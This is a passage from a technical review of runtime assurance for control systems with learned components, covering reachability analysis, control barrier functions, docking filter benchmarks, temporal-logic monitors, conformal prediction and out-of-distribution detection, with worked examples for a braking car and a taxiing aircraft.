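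The greatest loss often comes from simulating only one manoeuvre. Another of Hobbs and colleagues' examples is equivalent to an aircraft flying at constant speed near a straight fence, with a backup manoeuvre that always turns the same way. Suppose it turns left with a radius of 200 metres. Flying straight at the fence, the aircraft needs 200 metres of room. Flying parallel to the fence, it needs none if the fence is on its right. If the fence is on its left, it needs 400 metres because the turn first takes it towards the fence, whereas a right turn would need no room.

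### The best recovery against the worst disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* takes every possible manoeuvre into account. It treats safety as a game, like the one that produces a shield for the warehouse robot. The controller tries to keep the system inside the envelope, and a disturbance such as wind is treated as an opponent trying to force it out. Hsu and colleagues trace the method to Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Isaacs showed that the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader can be answered by calculating how close the pursuer gets.

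Let g(x) be the present margin in state x, which is negative outside the envelope. Let f(x, u, w) be the state that follows from command u and disturbance w. The value J at time step k is then

J_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of J_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }

The computation begins at the last time step, where J equals g, and works backwards. For each state, it finds the command that gives the best result against the worst disturbance, then keeps the smaller of that result and the current margin. When J stops changing from one step to the next, it equals the smallest margin the system will ever have under the best commands and the worst disturbances. The recoverable region contains the states where J is at least zero.

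For the car, suppose the disturbance can reduce braking from 5 to 4.5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second and 12 metres from the obstacle, J is 12 − 100/9, or about 0.9 metres. At 11 metres per second and the same distance, J is about −1.4 metres and the state is unrecoverable. For the aircraft flying parallel to the fence, the computation finds the turn away from the fence, whichever side it is on.

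Apart from numerical error, no method can give a larger region for the same disturbance bounds. However, the region is valid only if the backup controller uses the commands that the computation found. A region computed for an aircraft that can turn both ways is not valid if its backup controller can only turn left. The guarantee also fails if a disturbance exceeds its bound, but a very cautious bound shrinks the region.

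Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, list the method's advantages: it handles nonlinear motion and bounded disturbances, and good software is available for it. Its main weakness is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because the usual software computes J at every point of a grid. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion, which take 8 terabytes to store at eight bytes per point. A drone's position, orientation and their rates of change come to twelve variables.

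Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts it at five. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the method to systems that switch between modes of motion. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and it also grows with the square of the number of modes. As the paper notes, any finite grid gives only an approximate value, so engineers should not treat the line where J is zero as exact.

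### Control barrier functions

Once engineers have a region, a safety filter still has to work out which commands keep the system inside it. The Japanese mathematician Nagumo supplied the basis for this in the 1940s. If h is at least zero inside a set and negative outside it, then, under mild conditions, the set is invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point on the edge. A filter can't easily use this directly, because it would do nothing until the state was exactly on the edge. Ames and colleagues therefore apply a looser condition throughout the set:

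rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

α is a positive constant with units of 1/second. (In the general version, any increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace α·h.) With α = 1, a margin of 2 metres may shrink by at most 2 metres per second, and a margin of 0.5 metres by at most 0.5 metres per second. A margin that starts above zero therefore never reaches zero. If there is always a command that satisfies this condition, h is a *control barrier function*.

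For the car, let u be the commanded acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. Distance changes at the rate −v and speed at the rate u, so h = d − v²/(2a) changes at the rate −v − (v/a)·u. The condition becomes

−v − (v/a)·u ≥ −α·h

Rearranging this gives the highest acceleration that the filter can allow while the car is moving forward:

u ≤ −a + a·α·h/v

At d = 12 metres and v = 10 metres per second, h is 2 metres. With α = 1, the limit is −5 + 5 × 2/10, or −4 metres per second squared, so the car must brake at 4 or harder. If the primary controller is braking at 4.5, the filter passes its command through unchanged. If the controller commands a constant speed, the filter substitutes a command of −4.

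When a system has several limits and several commands, the filter finds the permitted command closest to the primary controller's by solving a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. For the car at 10 metres per second:

| Distance | Margin h | Highest acceleration, α = 1 | Highest acceleration, α = 3 |
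|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² | +25 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | +10 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | +2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With α = 1, a car holding this speed has to start braking at 20 metres, twice its stopping distance. With α = 3, it can wait until about 13 metres, but then it has to brake harder.

If the primary controller keeps commanding acceleration, the filter lets the car creep towards the obstacle ever more slowly without quite touching it. Engineers who want a gap of 1 metre have to measure d to a line 1 metre in front of the obstacle.

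They also have to choose h so that the command u immediately affects h's rate of change. Distance alone doesn't work because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

Finding a suitable h for a complicated system remains hard. Hsu and colleagues judged in 2023 that existing methods tended to work only for restricted classes of system and scaled poorly. They also noted that a smooth Hamilton-Jacobi value is a valid barrier function, so engineers who can compute one can use it in the filter.

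### When the filter requires braking that does not exist

The car's filter assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared. Suppose the road is wet, the brakes can deliver only 4, and an obstacle first comes into view 12 metres ahead. The car now needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle. But the filter still calculates a margin of 2 metres. It first requires braking of 4, which the brakes can just provide, but moments later it requires more.

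If the optimisation does not include the brakes' limit, it returns a command such as −4.3 and gives no sign that anything is wrong. If it does include the limit, it has no solution, because no acceleration is both at most −4.3 and at least −4. The program needs a rule for this case. If the rule is to brake as hard as possible from the start, the car hits the obstacle at 2 metres per second. If the rule is to pass on the primary controller's command, the car may hit it at 10 metres per second.

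A faulty filter can also appear to work on a wet road if the car is slow enough. With α = 1 and a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the filter starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle and never requires more than about 3.7 metres per second squared, so the car stays clear. At 20 metres per second, the required braking rises above 4.5. The car is already too close to stop by the time the requirement passes 4, so the filter's failure to find a solution comes too late to serve as a warning. Testers who tried only the lower speed would miss the fault.

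Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier condition can also bring a system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the region. Returning requires spare force. On a dry road, a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 9 metres from the obstacle, has a margin of −1 metre. The filter requires braking of 5.5 metres per second squared, but the brakes can deliver only 5, so the car cannot return to the region.

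The most direct remedy is a smaller region. If engineers use a = 4 in the formula, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. When the obstacle appears at 12 metres, h is −0.5, so the software detects at once that the car cannot stop in time and can brake fully or try to swerve. At 14 metres, the filter requires braking of 3.4, which the brakes can provide. Hobbs and colleagues give the general rule that some available command must satisfy the constraint at every state in the region. On a dry road, the smaller region makes the car keep 2.5 metres more distance than it needs at this speed. Engineers could instead keep a = 5 and exclude wet roads from the operating conditions, provided that the car can detect a wet road.

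A disturbance margin handles smaller errors, such as brakes that deliver up to 0.5 metres per second squared less than the command. Engineers have to subtract 0.5 from the filter's limit and also shrink the region. With the subtraction alone, the filter would require braking of 5.5 at the edge of the original region, again more than the brakes can provide. With both changes, using a = 4.5 for the region, the filter requires 4.6 at 12 metres and exactly 5 at the new edge.

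The system can also check a backup trajectory by simulating full braking with the force currently available. One of Hobbs and colleagues' algorithms does this for a range of disturbances and keeps the backup controller as a fallback. But the check depends on an accurate estimate of the road's grip. If the software assumes 5 on a road that allows 4, it will simulate a successful stop that the car cannot make.

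### Four filters on a simulated docking

An explicit region takes engineers more work beforehand than a simulated backup manoeuvre, but needs less computation during operation. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues measured the difference in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021). In their simulation, a 12-kilogram spacecraft approached another from 9.85 kilometres away, under a primary controller that ignored all limits. The envelope limited the spacecraft's speed to about 4.3 metres per second at 1 kilometre, 0.6 at 100 metres and 0.2 at contact. It also capped the speed along each axis at 10 metres per second.

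Two of the filters used an explicit region. The other two simulated a backup manoeuvre towards a parking orbit, where the spacecraft could stay without using fuel. Each pair consisted of a filter that switched controllers and one that corrected the command by optimisation. All four kept the spacecraft within its limits. The researchers averaged the computation times over 100 simulations and expressed them as multiples of the fastest:

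| Filter | Behaviour | Computation time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, switching | Held the spacecraft at the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit, optimisation | Acted earlier and never touched the limit | 3.25 |
| Simulated, switching | Chattered between the two controllers | 11.31 |
| Simulated, optimisation | Looked the same as the explicit optimisation | 13.33 |

They recommend explicit regions where engineers can compute them, and optimisation where the computer is fast enough.

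The timings are more informative than the safety result, because the task favoured the explicit filters. The researchers argue that the thrusters are strong enough to make the recoverable region equal to the whole envelope, which is rarely true. Their proof appears to compare the thrusters' force with a required acceleration without dividing by the spacecraft's mass. The stated condition fails when the mass is included. The conclusion probably still holds, because the cap of 10 metres per second rules out the proof's worst case, but an assessor should ask for a corrected proof.

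The simulated filters also have a gap, because they checked only five seconds ahead. In that time the thrusters can change the speed along each axis by only 0.4 metres per second. That is too little to show that the spacecraft would reach a parking orbit from most states, so the check did not establish safety for all time.

*Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, gives times in milliseconds for a related task in which one spacecraft inspects another. The researchers used the braking formula in another form, limiting the approach speed to √(2a·d), and tested only optimising filters. On a radiation-tolerant processor, the explicit filter took at most 0.42 milliseconds when tested alone, and the filter that simulated 20 steps of a backup manoeuvre took at most 9.2 milliseconds. A third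 filter, which had to solve a nonlinear problem, typically finished within 15 milliseconds, but in some cases it was still running when the researchers stopped it after 60 seconds, a delay that could leave the spacecraft without a command for a minute.

The researchers estimated that this task needs a new command at most once every 100 milliseconds and concluded that every filter except the nonlinear one was fast enough. But in their measurements, the explicit filter took up to 148 milliseconds on one commercial board, and a filter with a simulated manoeuvre took up to 543 milliseconds on another. Both delays occurred in tests that included states outside the safe region, where a late command is likely to do the most harm.

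### Learned certificates

A function such as V or h is a *certificate* if someone has proved that it meets the conditions for an invariant region. When a system has too many variables for a grid, engineers can train a neural network to approximate such a function. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* uses DeepReach, which trains a network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value. Hsu and colleagues describe other methods that learn barrier functions from expert demonstrations or examples of safe and unsafe states.

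A network trained only on whether each run ended in failure learns slowly and needs many failed runs. Training it on the margin g instead lets it learn from near misses as well.

These methods extend the calculation to systems that a grid cannot handle, but Hsu and colleagues warned in 2023 that filters based on such networks come with no guarantees, however useful they are in practice. The network may give a positive margin to a state from which the system is bound to fail. If engineers can prove that the network's error never exceeds 0.5 metres, they can subtract 0.5 metres from every margin, and the smaller region that remains will be valid.

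A barrier filter also needs an accurate estimate of how h changes with the state. Suppose a network gives the correct margin of 2 metres for the car at 12 metres, but overstates the effect of braking on that margin by a factor of two. With α = 1, the filter then requires braking of 2 metres per second squared instead of 4.

Testing on samples leaves a similar gap, because a network that makes no errors on thousands of randomly chosen states may still be wrong about a few others. These may well lie close to the edge of the region, where a small mistake changes the answer, and an aggressive primary controller will keep taking the system to that edge.

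One method in Hsu and colleagues' review does aim for a proof, using limits on how sharply the learned function can change. Engineers can check that the function meets the required conditions at closely spaced points and infer that it also meets them in between. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, the same problem that ruled out the grid.

The 2026 verifier by Akinwande and colleagues checks the network that controls a car in a simple braking task, not a learned certificate for a system with dozens of variables, so it does not close this gap. An assessor who receives such a certificate should ask whether its conditions were proved for every state in the region or only tested on samples.

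Even without that proof, a network can choose the backup manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues cite a filter whose backup controller is a neural network trained to approximate the best recovery. As long as the simulation of each manoeuvre is accurate, a poor suggestion makes the filter intervene earlier than necessary but does not make it accept an unsafe state.

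## Monitoring the system's state

Engineers can take their time checking a formula against a recording, but a monitor has to check it during the run. It receives new readings several times a second and has to report at each one, based only on what has happened so far.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use monitors that return "true" if every possible continuation of the run will satisfy the requirement, "false" if none will, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They write their requirements in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that describes sequences of events instead of measured quantities, but the same verdicts work for STL.

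For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor can reach a verdict at these moments:

| Requirement | Earliest "true" | Earliest "false" |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁: error always within 2 m | End of the run | First reading above 2 m |
| φ₂: error back below 1 m within 2 s | End of the run | 2 s after the error exceeds 1 m, if it has not dropped below 1 m |
| Reach the end of the taxiway within 180 s | On arrival | At 180 s |
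| Reach the end of the taxiway eventually | On arrival | Never |

The last row shows why "eventually" needs a deadline. An aircraft that has been parked for an hour could still set off, so no finite recording can show that it will never arrive. Abate and colleagues therefore accept only *safety properties*, which are requirements for which a finite part of the run is always enough to prove a violation. Adding a deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property.

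Even with deadlines, a verdict may take some time. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for calculating how much of a run the monitor needs to reach one. To check a comparison such as |e| ≤ 2, the monitor needs only the current reading. For two formulas joined by "and", it needs the longer of the lengths they require separately. For a time operator, it needs the length required by the formula inside, plus the time to the end of the operator's window.

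Suppose a car more than 1.25 metres from the centre of its lane must, within 5 seconds, begin a 5-second stretch inside that distance. The two windows add up to 10 seconds, so the monitor may need that long to confirm that the car has recovered. It can sometimes report a violation sooner. For example, a car outside the distance at exactly 5 seconds has already failed, because every permitted stretch includes that moment.

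### Keeping memory and computation bounded

A monitor rarely needs to store the whole run, which would eventually fill its memory. For φ₁, it can keep a single number, the smallest margin so far.

For φ₂, the monitor has to track the deadline. With ten readings a second, it can do this by counting the consecutive readings since the error exceeded 1 metre. The count returns to zero when the error drops below 1 metre, and the twenty-first reading in a row means that the deadline has passed. The monitor therefore has 22 states: the counts from 0 to 20, and "violated". Abate and colleagues describe monitors of this kind as *finite state machines*, which software can generate automatically from a formula. The machine stays the same size however long the run lasts. Once it reaches "true" or "false", it stays there, so engineers have to reset it to detect a second violation.

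Computing the margin of φ₂ takes slightly more memory, because the monitor has to find the best value in each 2-second window. At ten readings a second, the monitor stores 21 values. Memory use stays bounded because the window has a fixed length, which is another reason to give every "eventually" a deadline.

### Reporting a violation or predicting one

A monitor that waits for φ₁ to fail raises the alarm when the aircraft is already more than 2 metres from the line. Its report is useful to investigators, but no countermeasure can undo the violation.

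The simplest remedy is to set the monitor's limit well inside the true one. As calculated earlier, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees outward drifts another 0.44 metres before it straightens, so the monitor has to raise the alarm at 1.56 metres, or sooner to allow for its own delay. An aircraft pointing 20 degrees outward drifts 1.73 metres, so the alarm has to come at 0.27 metres. To set a fixed inner limit, engineers have to assume a largest heading error, and if they assume 20 degrees, the monitor will interrupt many aircraft that are in no danger.

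The alternative is to predict the violation. Abate and colleagues simulate the primary controller's planned commands and run the monitor on both the simulated and the real states. The system accepts the present command only if the simulation reaches a state from which the backup controller can meet the requirement, and the monitor does not reach "false" before that state.

In this method, the recoverable region depends on the monitor's state as well as the aircraft's. For example, an aircraft 1.2 metres from the line and parallel to it needs about 0.7 seconds to get back within 1 metre. It can still meet the 2-second deadline in φ₂ if it went past 1 metre half a second ago, but not if it did so 1.5 seconds ago. Its position and heading are the same in both cases, so a region computed only from them would miss this difference.

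The method needs an accurate model of the system and a list of the controller's future commands. A network that steers by camera has no such list, because its next command depends on an image the camera has not yet taken. Engineers can instead use recorded runs to learn how the system usually behaves.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, train a neural network to predict the rest of a run from its beginning. Since the prediction may be wrong, they use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. The direct version of their method works as follows:

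1. Engineers record many runs and divide them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. They train the predictor on the training set.
3. They cut each calibration run off at the same moment, let the predictor complete it, and compute the robustness of the completed run. They subtract the robustness of what really happened. The result is the run's *score*, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
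4. They choose an acceptable failure probability δ, sort the k scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This score is the margin C.
5. During operation, the monitor predicts the rest of the run at that same moment, computes its robustness and subtracts C. If the result is not above zero, the monitor raises the alarm.

Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that the taxiing aircraft will stay within 2 metres of the line for the next 3 seconds, and have 99 calibration runs (all figures are illustrative). The position is (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest score, or the fifth largest. If the five largest scores are 0.35, 0.37, 0.41, 0.48 and 0.62 metres, C is 0.35 metres.

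Suppose the predictor predicts that the aircraft will reach 1.5 metres from the line. The predicted robustness is 0.5 metres, and subtracting C leaves 0.15 metres, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the prediction is 1.7 metres, subtracting C leaves 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 metres, and the monitor raises the alarm even though the predicted path stays inside the limit.

The method works because, if the new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its still unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than C. That chance doesn't depend on how good the predictor is, but a poor predictor produces larger scores and more false alarms.

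### What the 95% covers

The guarantee holds on average over all runs, a property Lindemann and colleagues call *marginal coverage*. If nine runs in ten take place in bright light and the rest in the dark, a margin large enough for 99% of the bright runs but only 59% of the dark ones is still large enough for 95% of runs overall.

The guarantee limits violations without an alarm to 5% of all runs, not 5% of the runs without an alarm. If the monitor raises no alarm in half of the runs, up to 10% of those runs could still end in a violation.

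The 95% figure also applies to only one check at one fixed moment. A monitor that checks every second for three minutes has 180 chances to be wrong. Engineers can account for this by scoring each calibration run by its largest error over all 180 checks. The 95% then covers the whole run, but the margin is larger.

High confidence requires a lot of data because the position in step 4 must not exceed the number of scores. Engineers therefore need at least 1/δ − 1 calibration runs, which is 19 for 95% confidence and 999 for 99.9%. Aviation's figure of one in a billion would require nearly a billion runs, so conformal prediction cannot meet such a target by itself.

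Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in simulation with δ at 5%. They used 5,680 calibration runs for an F-16 that had to stay above a minimum altitude for the next 2 seconds. The margin covered the prediction error in 96 of 100 test runs, and none of the runs that the monitor passed fell below the minimum altitude.

They also tested two learned controllers that keep a car in its lane through a long left turn, with 200 calibration runs for each. One requirement limited the car's distance from the lane's centre, and the other was the 10-second recovery requirement described earlier. The margin covered the error in 92 to 98 of 100 runs, depending on the controller and requirement. The lowest figure is within the range expected from chance. In each case, the monitor passed at most two runs that then violated the requirement. These counts support the guarantee but do not measure how many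 good runs the monitor would have interrupted.

The direct version gives one number for the whole requirement and doesn't explain why an alarm was raised. The indirect version puts a margin around each predicted state and computes the worst robustness inside those margins. This shows which part of the requirement is at risk and when. In its original form, the indirect version divides δ among all the predicted time steps. The F-16 prediction has 200 steps, so each gets 0.025%, and engineers need at least 3,999 calibration runs. This is why the researchers did not use it for the cars.

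Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for extra calibration runs. They divide the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, then score each calibration run by its largest ratio. The minimum for 95% coverage is then 19 calibration runs again.

### When the new run is not like the old ones

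The argument assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information and the new run could equally have been a calibration run. A different runway, a wet surface or a retrained steering network breaks this assumption. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, give the example of calibrating on daytime images and operating at night. The monitor would still subtract the same C, and its output would not show that the 95% no longer applied.

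The robust version by Zhao and colleagues (2023) allows for a limited change in conditions. Engineers choose a bound ε on the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. For this distance, they add ε to the confidence level before choosing the score. With 99 scores, 95% confidence and an ε of 3%, they take the 98th score instead of the 95th. In the illustrative example, C rises from 0.35 to 0.48 metres, and the run with a predicted robustness of 0.5 metres only just passes. With an ε of 4%, C is 0.62 metres and the same run triggers an alarm.

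If ε is 5% or more, no number of recorded runs gives a finite margin. The permitted change must be smaller than the failure probability, so this version allows the least change when engineers want the highest confidence.

An example in the 2023 paper shows how restrictive this is. The researchers added random noise to a simulated F-16's altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. They aimed for 80% confidence and set ε to 0.142. The robust margin reached 80%, while the ordinary one fell short. But even though the runs differed only by that half foot of noise, an ε of 0.142 limits any guarantee to about 86%, however much data is used.

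Total variation distance is a poor measure of changes in sensor data because it can count a slight shift in every reading as a large difference. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* uses a measure that treats small changes to the data separately from large ones, which seems better suited to sensor noise.

Engineers also have to find ε. In a test on a simulated robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs under each set of conditions. An engineer with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those and would not need the robust version. The 2025 paper, which extends the method to swarms of drones, acknowledges that the exact value is often unknown and treats ε as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. This is reasonable, but the accuracy of the resulting percentage then depends on how well ε was guessed.

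Reweighting needs less new data. If runs in dim light make up 10% of the calibration set but 40% of the runs in service, each dim-light calibration run should count for more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate such weights using a small set of runs from the new conditions. They use the weights to learn formulas from data, but the weighting would work the same way for monitoring. Reweighting cannot help if the calibration set contains no runs in dim light.

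An *adaptive* margin instead accounts for some runs being harder to predict than others. In the version Zhao and colleagues describe, a second model estimates the likely error from the run so far, and the monitor scales C accordingly. For instance, the margin might double if the aircraft is already weaving. Smooth runs then cause fewer false alarms, but the second model was also built from the old data, so scaling alone does not protect against a changed environment.

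*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* describes a method that runs several statistical tests at once on incoming data to identify why the data has shifted, because the right response depends on the cause.

Once the monitor has a margin, using it to trigger a countermeasure is simple. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case robustness triggers a safety override. The prediction must still extend far enough ahead for the override to work, so a car that needs three seconds to stop needs at least three seconds of warning.

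### SYSAI and R2U2

Researchers at NASA and Boeing have combined a tool that finds a system's limits during development with one that checks them during operation. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) applies both tools to the camera-based centreline tracker whose requirements appeared earlier. All the tests took place in a flight simulator, with the aircraft taxiing along a runway.

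The first tool, SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), builds a statistical model that predicts from the starting conditions whether a simulation run will succeed. It picks each new run to improve the model as much as possible, often near the boundary between success and failure. Choosing runs carefully matters because each one takes about three minutes, He and Schumann report.

With a limit of 30 feet from the centreline, almost no runs succeeded. At 40 feet about half did, and aircraft that started on the left did much better than those on the right. The safe region is lopsided, so a single limit on the starting distance would describe it badly. The success rate also fell in the early morning, when the images were darker than those used in training.

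The second tool, R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive and Unobtrusive Unit), reads the system's signals, typically once or ten times a second, and checks whether they satisfy temporal formulas. If an important formula fails, a switch can replace the network with a fallback, such as dead reckoning or stopping the aircraft.

Some of R2U2's formulas use past readings. One allows a heading output outside ±10 degrees unless it has lasted for 2 seconds, which the monitor can check at every reading without waiting for future ones. Another allows at most three such lapses in 20 seconds. R2U2 also adds up errors over time to detect a steady bias, and analyses the frequencies in a signal to detect weaving. These checks can find persistent small errors that a limit on single readings would miss.

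SYSAI and R2U2 work together to handle dirt on the lens. SYSAI simulated a black square at different places in the image and mapped its effect on the aircraft. The square did no harm in many places, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the system fail. During operation, a conventional program locates the obstruction, R2U2 compares its location with the map, and a temporal formula checks that the obstruction persists. The monitor therefore doesn't have to shut the network down for every obstruction.

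He and Schumann later added a second network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. R2U2 can switch to it when dirt covers a part of the image that the first network depends on. In another example, R2U2 switches networks only if the image has been fuzzy for 10 seconds and the new network has not been active in the past 20 seconds. These conditions prevent rapid switching back and forth, but at 5 metres per second, a heading error of 3 degrees would use up the aircraft's 1.5-metre margin in less than 6 seconds. Such long waits are suitable for choosing the better of two working networks but too long for responding to a dangerous error.

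The design is convincing because simulation determines which conditions are worth an alarm. But neither paper measures how often the monitor detects a real failure or raises a false alarm, which an assessor would still need to know. The signals are also a weakness, because in the first study the cross-track error and heading that R2U2 checks are the network's own outputs. He et al. say that a more realistic study would add other signals, such as satellite navigation and runway maps.

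### Allowing for errors in the estimated state

Every monitor works with an estimate of the state. Lindemann and colleagues assume that readings up to the present are exact, which is never quite true of a real vehicle. For φ₁, allowing for an error of up to 0.3 metres tightens the limit from 2 metres to 1.7.

For φ₂, the subtraction lowers the 1-metre limit to 0.7 metres in both places it appears, so the monitor starts its clock when the estimated error exceeds 0.7 metres and stops it only when the estimate drops below that. The earlier trace of 0.4, 1.3, 1.6 and 0.8 metres satisfied φ₂ by 0.2 metres. With the subtraction, its margin is −0.1 metres, so the monitor can no longer confirm that the aircraft met the deadline. Before subtracting, engineers should rewrite the formula without "not", as the indirect version of conformal prediction also requires. "Not" reverses the sign of the margin,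 so subtracting the error inside it would make the monitor less cautious.

Some margins magnify errors in the state estimate. The braking car's margin is d − v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared and an obstacle 26 metres away, the car appears to have 1 metre to spare. If the distance could be wrong by 0.5 metres and the speed by 0.5 metres per second, the car may need 26.3 metres to stop and have only 25.5. These errors reduce the margin by almost 1.8 metres, mostly because of the speed, so the car should already be braking.

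Conformal prediction can cover estimation and prediction errors together if engineers compute the real robustness of each calibration run from surveyed positions rather than from the network's estimates. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 0.5 metres too close to the line. If engineers treated its estimates as the truth, the same error would appear in both the predicted and the supposedly real robustness, so the two would agree and the scores would be close to zero. The monitor would then subtract almost nothing, although every estimate was half a metre too favourable.

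During operation, a monitor that takes the system's position from the network will repeat the network's mistakes. Subtracting a margin helps only while the network's errors stay within the assumed bound, and a bad enough failure will exceed it. A filter that blends the network's output with satellite navigation is only partly independent, because a wrong estimate from the network still shifts the result towards the error.

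An independent source may be less precise. If satellite navigation is accurate to 1 metre, the monitor has to raise the alarm when the aircraft appears to be 1 metre from the line to enforce the 2-metre limit. But an aircraft that is 0.5 metres from the line, a normal deviation, may appear to be 1.5 metres away, so the monitor would often stop it unnecessarily. Engineers then have to buy a better receiver, widen the limit if the pavement allows it, or accept the unnecessary stops.

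## Monitoring the learned component's inputs and outputs

When a network misses an obstacle, any monitor that relies on the network's output misses it too. Suppose the car that needs 25 metres to stop has an obstacle 30 metres ahead, but its camera network misses it and reports 200 metres of clear road. The state monitor calculates a margin of 175 metres instead of 5 and raises no alarm.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional monitor can infer the state from a second source, but that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Engineers therefore also look for warning signs in the images the network receives, its internal activity and its output. These signs are indirect, so engineers have to measure how well each one predicts errors.

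### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty monitor flags inputs that are unlike the training data. The simplest kind checks a few properties of the whole image. Dario and colleagues used brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They recorded how each property was distributed over the training images and set limits that excluded the most extreme values. The monitor treats an image as novel if any property falls outside its limits.

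These properties reveal little about what the image contains, since a taxiway with a truck on it can be as bright as an empty one. An *autoencoder*, which is more sensitive to content, is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on the learned component's training images, so it becomes good at rebuilding images of that kind. A large *reconstruction error*, the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes monitors based on autoencoders and related networks, and their evaluation on airport images, driving data and an autonomous underwater vehicle.

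Averaging the error over the whole image can hide a small object. If the usual error is 0.02 per pixel, and a truck covering 1% of the image has an error of 0.5, the average rises only to about 0.025 (illustrative figures).

Another method measures distance in *feature space*. The inner layers of a network turn each image into a list of numbers, its features, which the last layer uses to produce the answer. Engineers calculate the average μ of these features over the training images, and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new image with features x is

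d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average, in standard deviations. With two uncorrelated features, an image that is 3 standard deviations from the average on one and 4 on the other has a distance of 5. For a classifier, engineers calculate the distance to the average of each class and use the smallest.

The Mahalanobis distance can only reflect differences that the network has learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. The distance achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.537, which means that a randomly chosen novel image received a higher novelty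 score than a randomly chosen familiar one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they computed the distance using only the features that best revealed one kind of novel image, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one kind of novelty worked worse on others, so engineers would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

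### The network's own uncertainty

A classifier gives each possible label a score, and the scores add up to one. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the highest score falls below a threshold. The highest raw score often overstates the chance that its label is correct, so engineers *calibrate* the scores on images with known labels, adjusting them until, for example, about 90% of predictions with a score of 0.9 are correct. Calibrated scores match accuracy only on average, and only for images like the ones used for calibration.

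An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. Suppose five networks estimate an aircraft's heading. Estimates of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 degrees largely agree, but estimates of −6, 1, 4, 9 and −2 degrees would cause the monitor to raise an alarm. Five networks need about five times as much computation as one, and they may all make the same mistake because they learned from the same images.

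Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about a label is different from unfamiliarity with the input. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs may be unsure about an ambiguous picture of a cat, although cats are familiar. It may also confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the picture contains features that separate dogs from cats. The researchers found that ensembles, larger models and more data did not remove this mismatch.

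For a runtime guard, the confident mistake about the aeroplane is more dangerous than the ambiguous cat, because a monitor based on uncertainty raises no alarm. An alarm about the cat is still useful, because the network may well be wrong about it even though the picture is not novel.

### Activations inside the network

Engineers can also check whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity when it answers correctly. The check that rejected some of TaxiNet's images worked this way.

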